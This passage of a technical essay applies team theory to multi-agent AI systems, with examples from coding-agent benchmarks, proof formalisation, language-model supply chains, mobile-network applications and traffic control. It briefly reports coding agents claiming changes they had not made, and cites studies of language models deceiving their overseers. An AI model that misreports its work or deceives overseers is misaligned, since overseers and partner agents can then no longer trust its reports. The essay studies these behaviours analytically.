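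Training a coordinator and participants together on contract problems raised their score from 12.0% to 22.4%. The coordinator learned to ask short questions and to question every participant. It did the same on merger agreements, a type of document it had not trained on, but the score there rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%. Each result comes from a single training run, and Park and colleagues chose the model version by its score on the same financial and contract problems that show the largest gains.

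The averages of 22.9 and 19.9 points also depend on the choice of problems and models. Park and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once when given all the facts. This rules out problems that nobody could solve, but it also favours the single model in the comparison and probably widens the communication gap. Several of the eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma 3, are more than a year old, and newer models may have smaller gaps.

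### Two coding agents and one codebase

Software makes it easier to judge teams, because tests can check whether their combined work runs. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same program. The features are compatible, but they usually require changes to the same code. Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the program, but the two can message each other at any time. The team succeeds if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

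Teams of two GPT-5 or two Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, with each agent building one feature, succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both. Either agent could have sent its partner the full description of its feature, so the information loss should be small. Messages reduced conflicts when the agents' changes were merged, but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one failed run, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use.

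Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. Another 32% involved broken promises, such as an agent reporting a change it had not made. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as unanswered questions.

In the version of the study presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. The best policies must do at least as well as the humans' policies, so about 60 percentage points of the agents' 70% failure rate on those tasks were policy loss.

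In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell further as the team grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each new agent brought another feature, some decline was inevitable. But the decline was steeper than it would have been if each feature had succeeded or failed independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, which would give success rates of 57% with three features and 47% with four.

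Teams can also beat a single agent. A rerun that CooperBench (2026) published in May used the newer GPT-5.5:

| Arrangement | Success rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent builds both features | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two agents share code through Git, a version-control system | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| A lead and a member share a task list and notes, and the lead combines the work | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

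The single agent already had both descriptions, so the lead's team must have won by making better use of the same information. The lead typically worked for about two more minutes after the other agent had finished, combining the code and rerunning tests. A single agent might also have improved with an extra round of checking. In 32% of pairs without a lead, both agents copied the same partner's feature and lost the other one, so they ended with identical code.

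*AgentRoom* (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents given the same amount of computing. Agents that worked at the same time without coordinating did worse than one agent. The teams' gains came from letting agents claim files, announce their progress and look up what others were doing. All the main results come from one type of web program and rely mostly on a language model's judgement of quality.

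Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *TeamBench* that teams improve performance where single agents struggle but reduce it where single agents already do well. When a single agent is strong, a team has less policy loss to remove but still has to coordinate.

### Giving an agent its partner's task

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the two losses. Its benchmark, ParallACT, gives two coding agents requests from different people. In "contradictory" pairs, both requests need changes to the same code, and separate solutions can't simply be merged, although one program can satisfy both. In "complementary" pairs, the two pieces of code have to fit together, for example by using the same data format.

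The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent has both tasks | 62% | 86% |
| Second agent starts from the first one's finished code | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Each knows the other exists, but can't send messages | 26% | 60% |
| Messages in a shared file | 20% | 63% |
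| Messages at agreed checkpoints, in private inboxes | 32% | 77% |
| Messages in a shared file, and each receives the other's task | 56% | 83% |

Agents that don't know about each other lack information that would change what they should do, so some of their 46-point shortfall on contradictory tasks is probably information loss. They also aren't quite a team in Radner's sense, since the members of such a team agree on their policies in advance.

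Agents with a message channel could each begin by sending their whole task to the other, which would put them in the same position as the agents in the last row. In practice, agents with the shared file succeeded on 20% of contradictory tasks, and agents that also received each other's task succeeded on 56%. The 36-point difference is policy loss, because one message in each direction could have supplied the missing text. The last 6 points, between 56% and 62%, amount to three tasks out of 50. Six combinations of open-weight models and coding software showed the same pattern on average, with success rates of 60% for one agent, 24% for agents with messages in a shared file, and 48% when each agent also received the other's task.

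The message logs help explain the difference. Most agents sent messages before they started editing, but their partners read only 21–23% of messages before making their own first edit and left about a third unread. When agents with contradictory tasks knew each other's task, they named one agent to handle the disputed code in 85% of their conversations about those tasks. Runs in which they did so succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. In 15% of conversations, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew, which in effect left a single controller.

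More information sometimes made results worse. Agents that took turns overwrote their predecessor's work in 30% of handovers when they could also see the history of earlier edits, and in 15% when they could not. Agents with the history often mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at their own task. An ideal agent could have ignored the history, so any harm from seeing it was policy loss.

The single agent's 62% is also not the centralised optimum. With access to the tests, a single agent solved 98% of the contradictory tasks. Some of its failures without the tests may be due to details that the written requests did not specify, which no arrangement of agents could have recovered from the requests alone.

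### What a team gains in time

Team theory takes no account of how long the work takes, but several language models working at once may finish sooner than one. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, therefore compare teams with networks of computers. A standard result from that field, Amdahl's law, says that if a fraction p of a job can run in parallel, s workers can make it faster by a factor of at most

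1/((1 − p) + p/s)

With five workers, the limit is 3.57 if 90% of the job can run in parallel, but only 1.19 if 20% can.

Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of up to five identical agents coding projects with 20 subtasks. In one experiment, each agent received its subtasks in advance. In the other, the agents divided the work among themselves.

| Median result | Subtasks assigned in advance | Agents divide the work |
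|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to one agent | 1.36× | 0.88× |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

Agents that divided the work themselves were usually slower than one agent. They wrote to the same file at the same time, replaced each other's code and started subtasks before the prerequisites were ready. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds without finishing anything. Their one advantage was that a fast agent could take over work from a slow one.

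Team theory would recommend assigning subtasks in advance, since the members can then follow an agreed plan without exchanging messages. Most of the damage from self-organisation is therefore policy loss. Amdahl's limit, by contrast, comes from the order in which the work has to happen, and would apply even if every agent knew everything. On the most sequential projects, teams with assigned subtasks used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and worked 1.13 times as fast.

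A compromise between central control and self-organisation may work better than either, but the evidence is weak. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested fifteen settings, from full central control to none, and found that an intermediate one had the highest accuracy in five of six comparisons. But thirteen of the fifteen settings were intermediate, so even if all were equally good, an intermediate one would come out on top by chance in about five of six comparisons.

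### Teams that formalised major proofs

Much larger teams have succeeded at work that looks harder than any of these benchmarks. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math describes how dozens of agents, directed by its staff, produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how a team of similar size, directed by one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

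These teams had a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. The checker lets the agents divide a proof into lemmas, smaller results that later steps build on. To use a lemma, an agent needs only its formal statement, not its proof. A short message therefore carries everything the next agent needs, much like the single number that each enterprise sends in Groves and Radner's model.

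The checker also addresses the broken promises that Khatua and colleagues found among coding agents. If an agent reports that it has proved a lemma, its partners can run the checker instead of taking its word. An ideal reasoner who had read the proof would learn nothing from the verdict, because it follows from the proof. But the checker catches real agents' mistakes before others build on them, which reduces the policy loss.

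Coupling remains wherever agents have to agree on definitions and statements. If one agent changes a definition, lemmas that others have proved may no longer be compatible with it. The checker also can't verify that a formal statement expresses the theorem the mathematicians intended. Someone has to settle those questions for the whole team, which may be one reason both projects had people in charge.

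Neither project shows whether the team lost anything by dividing the work, or how much. Finding out would require a comparison with a single agent given the same model, checker and total amount of computing. That agent might have needed far longer than 24 days, or it might have avoided duplicated work and finished with less computing. The projects' success shows that good policies for such teams exist, at least when every agent can check the others' work.

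## Agents that each run one component of a working system

Agents that divide a proof can finish their parts separately and let a checker confirm that the parts fit, but in a supply chain, a mobile network or a road system, each agent's actions change the conditions the others face, often after a delay. Among these systems, supply chains are the best place to look for the two losses, because operations researchers have known the optimal policy for some supply chains since 1960.

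### The serial supply chain

In a serial supply chain, goods pass down a line of stages, such as a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer, while orders pass up it. The *beer game*, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, gives each stage to one player. Every week, the players see their own stock, their backlog of unfilled orders, the latest incoming order and the latest delivery. Each then decides how much to order from the next stage up. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players may not communicate. Together they try to minimise the chain's total cost, which includes a charge for every unit in stock and every unit that is late.

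The stages depend on each other. A stage can't ship goods until its supplier delivers them, and the supplier learns about demand only from that stage's orders.

Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, describe the solution that Clark and Scarf found in 1960. It applies if demand in each period is independent and follows the same distribution, and if only the retailer pays for lateness. Each stage should then follow a *base-stock policy*, which keeps its stock on hand plus stock on order, minus its backlog, at a fixed level. After the first period, this means ordering what its customer has just ordered. Every stage can do this with local observations, and its orders pass the customers' demand up the chain unaltered. If orders arrived instantly, dividing control would lose no information.

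In *Decentralized Supply Chains Subject to Information Delays*, Chen (1999) studied a supply chain whose members are divisions of one firm. Their managers see only local inventory but share the goal of optimising the whole chain. Chen derived the team's optimal rules and showed how they depend on the time information takes to travel.

To see how much a delay can cost, suppose a shop orders from a factory with unlimited supplies, and shipments take two weeks. Weekly sales are independent and roughly normal, with a mean of 8 cases and a standard deviation of 2. At the end of each week, each case left in the shop costs 0.50 and each case it is short costs 1.00. The lowest expected weekly cost is about 0.545 times the standard deviation of the sales that the factory can't yet know about when it ships.

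- A central controller sees each week's sales at once. Only the next two weeks are unknown, with a standard deviation of 2√2, so C = 1.54.
- If the shop's orders take two weeks to reach the factory, four weeks of sales are unknown, with a standard deviation of 4, so T = 2.18.

The information loss is 0.64 a week, or 41% of the centralised optimum. With a shipping delay of L weeks and an order delay of l weeks, the ratio T/C is √((L + l)/L). The loss also depends on how unpredictable sales are, so if the shop always sold 8 cases, the order delay would cause no loss.

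Orders can also become distorted as they pass from stage to stage. *Decentralized Serial Supply Chains Subject to Order Delays and Information Distortion* (2005) shows that sharing real-time sales data with every stage can reduce the damage from both problems. In the one-shop example, sharing this data would remove the whole 0.64.

### One learned stage among three known ones

Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues trained a neural network to run one stage of a simulated beer game while base-stock policies ran the other three. The network's input was only the recent history of its own stage. The table shows how much more the chain cost than when base-stock policies ran all four stages, averaged over the four stages the network could run.

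| Customer demand | Average gap | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 units, equally likely | 2.31% | Optimal, apart from rounding |
| Normal, mean 10 | 5.80% | Levels from Clark and Scarf's method |
| 0 to 8 units, equally likely | 12.58% | Approximate levels, because every stage pays for lateness |
| 4 units for four periods, then 8 | 41.50% | Levels suited to constant demand of 8 |

The benchmark players also act on local observations, so in the first two rows their cost is close to the team optimum T, and the gap is policy loss. Measuring the information loss would require C as well.

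The last two gaps are less informative. When demand rose from 4 to 8, a learned manufacturer lowered the cost by 13%, so the benchmark in that case must be worse than T. The average gap of 41.5% is a percentage of a very small cost, 0.34.

The learning agent needed a reward that included its partners' costs. In the simplest version, only the retailer pays when orders are late, so any other stage that minimised its own cost would order nothing. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues therefore adjusted the agent's rewards after each game according to the whole team's result.

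They also paired the network with players that follow Sterman's formula, a model of how people over- and under-react to shortages. With four such players, the simplest version of the game cost 45.13 per period, compared with 2.07 for four base-stock players. Replacing only the manufacturer with a base-stock player lowered the cost to 31.52, while replacing it with a network trained alongside the other three players lowered it to 6.64. The base-stock rule is optimal for the manufacturer when the other stages also follow it, but it did much worse than the network when they followed Sterman's formula.

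All four teams had the same local observations, so nearly all the difference between 45.13 and 2.07 is policy loss. One well-trained component removed about 90% of it. But Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues tested only one learned agent at a time, so their results don't show how well four would do together.

### A language model at every stage

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) also used a simulation in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, with a language model in charge of each stage of the supply chain. Customers bought 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week after that.

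| Model at each stage | Mean cost over 25 weeks | Highest cost in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | 952 | 1,353 |

Long and colleagues report that six student teams playing the same game had an average cost of 6,739, but the team costs they list average 6,239. The best team's cost was 1,583, almost exactly the untrained Qwen model's average.

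Long and colleagues don't report the optimal cost, but the trained agents reached a cost of 952 with only local observations. Policy loss therefore accounted for at least 633 of the untrained Qwen team's cost and about 3,000 of the cost for each of the other two models.

Even a cost of 952 looks high, since it is equivalent to holding about 19 surplus cases, more than two weeks' sales, at every stage in every week. Some spare stock makes sense for agents that don't know demand will stay at 8, but demand changes only once in the game, rising by 4 cases a week. If orders take a week to reach the next stage, as in the example prompt, news of the rise can reach the factory three weeks after it reaches the retailer. The factory would then be 12 cases behind, which one larger order could correct. This delay alone seems unlikely to explain costs of this size.

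In another test, customers bought 4 cases every week, yet the agents' orders still varied from run to run, and more so at the factory than at the retailer. Having each agent take a majority vote over 10 or even 100 sampled answers didn't help. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy, so more samples repeat the same mistakes.

Their simplified mathematical model shows why small errors grow along a chain. Each stage forecasts demand by smoothing its incoming orders, then aims for a stock position of θ times the forecast, plus a random error with variance σ². If the latest order has weight λ in the forecast, each stage multiplies the variance of incoming orders by at least

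Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. The retailer's own errors give its orders a variance of 2σ². The factory amplifies errors from all the stages below it and adds its own, so its orders have a variance of at least 2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + Γ³), or about 56σ². This is about 28 times the variance of the retailer's orders, even though every stage makes errors of the same size.

### What sharing demand revealed

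In games of 20 weeks, Long and colleagues also gave every stage the current customer demand.

| Model | Cost with local information | Cost with shared demand | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 2,710 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 377 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 | 1,559 | 521 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 728 | 678 | 50 |

The value of this information to an ideal team is the same whichever model plays, so the large differences in the last column must come from the policies. That value can't exceed 728, because a team with only local information achieved a cost of 728 and costs can't be negative. At least 1,982 of GPT-4o mini's reduction therefore came from its agents making better use of what they knew. Shared demand may have been easier to interpret than a partner's erratic orders.

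The Qwen team's reduction may be zero. If its costs varied as much as they did in the longer games, and each average again covers 30 runs, the standard error of the difference is about 50, as large as the difference.

More data sometimes made performance worse, and any such harm is policy loss. Giving GPT-4o mini five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility lowered its cost by 69%, but more advanced models did worse with this information than with current demand alone. Inventory data often made orders swing more.

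A spending limit, by contrast, reduced costs by 3% to 41% in these games. Part of this gain might come from information that the limit passed to the other stages, because Long and colleagues describe one such limit as twice the total customer demand, which only the retailer observes. The rest looks like a reduction in policy loss, since restricting what agents may do can't lower the team optimum.

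Training one shared model on the experience of all four stages cut the cost from 1,585 to 952, but training a separate model for each stage on its own costs made the team do worse than with no training. Long and colleagues attribute the difference to system-wide feedback. But they also say that for their main results they rewarded each agent for its own later costs, because that version worked best. The benefit may therefore come more from pooling the experience of all four stages, or from giving every stage the same policy, than from a common reward.

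### Two applications on one mobile network

Open RAN is a design for mobile networks that lets an operator combine control applications from different vendors. Zhang, Zhou and Erol-Kantarci (2022), in *Team Learning-Based Resource Allocation for Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN)*, simulated two such applications in a network with four base stations and 30 moving users. One sets the transmission power on each block of radio spectrum, and the other assigns each block to a user. Both can read channel quality, transmission rates, current power and the amount of data waiting to be sent.

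The two decisions depend on each other because they apply to the same spectrum. High power on a block is of little use if the user assigned to that block has almost no data waiting. High power also interferes with neighbouring base stations.

When each application learned separately, neither received information about the other's next action. In the team version, the power application sent its intended setting to the allocation application, which responded, and the power application then chose its final setting. With heavy traffic, this raised throughput by about 8% and reduced the share of dropped packets by 64.8%. With lighter traffic, throughput rose by 4.6%.

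Team theory suggests that most of this gain came from reducing policy loss. The application chooses its intended power setting by applying its policy to its observations, so a partner that knew both could work out the setting. The two could also follow an agreed rule without exchanging messages, such as always giving the strongest block to the user with the longest queue. But some information loss is possible, because the allocation agent at each base station considers only that station's users. Zhang and colleagues did not compute a central optimum, so the total shortfall is unknown. The team version also had an extra neural network and a second round of decisions, which may account for part of its advantage.

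The rewards don't quite match team theory's assumption of a common objective either. The power application's reward counts the throughput of the whole network, while each allocation agent's counts only its own base station. An allocation agent has no reason to avoid interference that harms other stations.

Training such applications together is harder in practice than in a simulation. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) notes that large-scale joint simulation is impractical because different developers build the applications independently and most are not open source. Each vendor may then update its application against old versions of the others, which is why the six power-supply agents overshot. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes research on the resulting trade-off, in which more sharing makes conflicts easier to resolve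 but leaves vendors less independent.

*A Comparative Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023) compared 12 learned applications on Colosseum, a network emulator that includes real radio hardware. The paper says that designing such applications without creating conflicts is an open challenge.

### A coordinator for motorway ramps

In traffic, a shock such as the evening rush reaches every component at about the same time. Cars that one expressway ramp lets in can also add to congestion further along, and a controller that monitors only its own ramp can't determine how much of a growing queue is due to the rush. *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) simulates eight ramps on an expressway in Changchun. Simple controllers adjusted the flow of cars every minute, and every three minutes a language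 model reviewed the whole system and chose an operating mode for each ramp.

The language model works much like the coordinator that Nayyar and colleagues used in their proofs, although it has access to much more than common information. It chooses the modes, and the ramps' controllers apply them to fresher readings, so the system doesn't have to rely only on old data or only on local data.

He and colleagues report that the arrangement outperformed both the ramp controllers without a coordinator and several other coordinators. They trained the model in a simplified traffic simulation and tested it in a more realistic one. The comparison with uncoordinated ramps doesn't separate the value of seeing the whole road from the value of a better-trained policy. An experimenter could separate them by training the same language model to choose each ramp's mode from that ramp's readings alone.

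### Components with different owners

A natural objection is that companies along a supply chain, or vendors on a mobile network, don't share an objective. In *Decentralized multi-echelon supply chains*, Lee and Whang (1999) studied chains in which each manager maximises a separate performance measure, and pointed out that the whole chain may then be less efficient. In another beer game played by language models, from *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), each agent minimises its own stage's cost.

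*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) makes the objection for AI agents in general. In a principal-agent problem, a principal delegates work to an agent that has private information and different goals, and that may hide what it knows or does. For example, an employer who sees only how much gold a miner finds can't tell whether a poor month was due to bad luck or low effort. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which language models deceived their overseers to pursue goals of their own. They argue that private information is not a problem if the agents' incentives are aligned and their reports are truthful.

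The four applications in *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) have different goals, even though one operator runs them all.

| Application | What it adjusts | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility robustness | Handovers between cells | Fewer failed connections |
| Load balancing | Handover offsets | Spreading users across cells |
| Coverage and capacity | Transmission power | Balancing coverage and capacity |
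| Energy saving | Which cells are on | Lower energy use |

If the energy application tries to lower power and the coverage application tries to raise it, they might disagree even after sharing all their information. The operator has to decide how much coverage a unit of energy is worth. This gives the network a single cost function, for which both losses are well defined. The conflict-management system in *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage* similarly compares the expected loss from leaving a conflict alone with the cost of intervening and the loss that would remain. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) adds the option of waiting to see whether the network recovers, which reduced unnecessary interventions by 30% in simulations of the conflict over power.

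The earlier power-supply example shows what team theory can still contribute when the agents have different owners. Here λ = 1, the targets are uncorrelated, and each agent's cost is the penalty for missing its own target plus either half or all of the penalty for straining the supply. The table gives the system's expected cost when each agent minimises its own cost.

| Each agent pays for | Sees only its own target | Sees both targets |
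|---|---|---|
| Half the strain | 1.111 | 0.750 |
| All the strain | 1.000 | 0.667 |

An agent that pays for only half the strain uses too much power, because the other agent bears the rest. Charging each agent for the full strain lowers the cost from 1.111 to 1, the team optimum. The operator can refund a fixed sum so that it doesn't collect twice as much as the strain costs. Chen proved a similar result for supply chains, showing that a firm's owner can run the divisions as cost centres without hurting overall performance.

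No system of charges can lower the cost below 1 while each agent sees only its own target. Even agents with perfectly aligned incentives incur the remaining information loss of 0.333, so Rauba and colleagues' argument that private information is harmless holds only if the agents' reports are complete and arrive in time. In the first row, the shortfall from the centralised optimum is 0.444, of which 0.333 is information loss and 0.111 comes from the agents' conflicting interests. Without a category for interests, that 0.111 would be counted as policy loss.

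When the agents' interests conflict, however, moving to the right-hand column requires more than team theory. If total demand is above plan and each agent is penalized for half the strain, an agent can gain by overstating its target, because the other will then cut back. Letting such agents exchange messages is therefore not equivalent to giving them a shared observation. The operator needs either readings that the agents can't falsify or a scheme that rewards honest reports, and principal-agent theory is the right tool for designing that scheme.

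### Models and channels that change

Agents can share an objective and still disagree about the world. One supplier may expect a jump in sales to last while another expects it to fade. The expected cost then depends on whose probabilities an analyst uses, so T has no single value until the analyst chooses a model for evaluating the system. Under that model, any increase in expected cost caused by an agent's mistaken beliefs counts as policy loss, because the best team policy would not have relied on them.

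The information structure can also change while the system is running. Suppose the shop in the earlier example was set up when its orders reached the factory immediately. It keeps the sum of stock on its shelves, goods in transit and unfilled orders at 17.2 cases. If a data link fails and orders start taking two weeks to get there, orders on their way to the factory will account for about 16 more cases of that total, and the shelves will usually be empty.

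The weekly cost rises from 1.54 to 14.8. Only 0.64 of the increase is unavoidable with the slower link. One extra order of about 16.5 cases would raise the total to the right level and remove the rest of the increase. The shop's old policy was optimal, and the shop itself has not changed.

A system can be designed to change its own information structure. *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints* (Frost and Nieße, 2026) simulates a neighbourhood where agents manage wind turbines, solar panels, batteries and households, and an attacker falsifies the power values in one agent's messages. A central controller responds by sending all agents a new communication network that excludes the compromised agent. A local controller can warn only its neighbours, and it may lack the information to reassign the excluded agent's job.

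Privacy rules limit how well the system can detect such an attack. None of the detectors was reliable without access to the contents of messages, and detectors that watched a single agent worked best. Frost and Nieße therefore propose combining local detectors that can read messages with a central one that can't.

Each communication network has its own team optimum. If all agents learn of a change in the network at the same time, the designer can prepare a set of policies for each network in advance. If only some agents learn of it, the change becomes private information, and agents may go on interpreting one another's actions by rules that no longer apply.

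### Estimating the losses in a particular system

An engineer can work out in four steps how much a divided system loses. For example, suppose the two learned agents that run the shop and factory have an average cost of 3.00 a week. The measurements in this example are invented.

1. **Map who sees and affects what.** List each component's observations, actions, delays and reward, including indirect channels such as shared logs or limits based on someone else's data. This doesn't measure either loss, but it shows where information loss can occur. In the example, the factory needs to know recent sales, and only the shop has seen them.

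2. **Compute a centralised lower bound.** Subtracting it from the system's cost gives the two losses together, here 3.00 − 1.54 = 1.46. A trained central controller may not reach C. An oracle that knows the future gives a valid lower bound, but often a loose one. Barati and Hu (2026), in *gym-invmgmt*, a benchmark for inventory control, use such an oracle as a reference. They keep it separate from controllers that have a demand forecast and from those that see only past demand. For the shop, an oracle's cost would be zero, and comparing the agents with it would count 1.54 of ordinary uncertainty about future sales as a cost of dividing control.

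3. **Give one agent another's observations and retrain the whole team.** The change in cost is the value of that channel to these particular learners, and it includes any change in their policy loss. Retraining the team for the same time with a scrambled version of the new data helps to separate the value of the information from the effect of more training. Suppose that the cost falls to 2.10 when the factory sees sales at once. Now that no relevant information is divided, the remaining 0.56 above C is all policy loss.

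4. **Swap in separately trained partners.** Their observations must be the same as before. If the cost rises, the original agents were relying on a convention, and the new pairing has a larger policy loss. If it falls, the original team's policy loss was at least as large as the drop. Suppose that a factory agent from another training run lowers the cost from 3.00 to 2.50. The original policy loss is then at least 0.50, and the information loss is at most 2.50 − 1.54 = 0.96.

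In the third step, sharing sales data lowered the cost by 0.90, but the information loss is only 0.64, so at least 0.26 of the improvement came from better policies.

Experiments alone can't show that any of the information loss is unavoidable, because they can only lower the upper limit on T. Proving that T is above C requires a calculation, such as the one that gives 2.18 for the shop. With that figure, the engineer can divide the original shortfall of 1.46 exactly into an information loss of 0.64 and a policy loss of 0.82.
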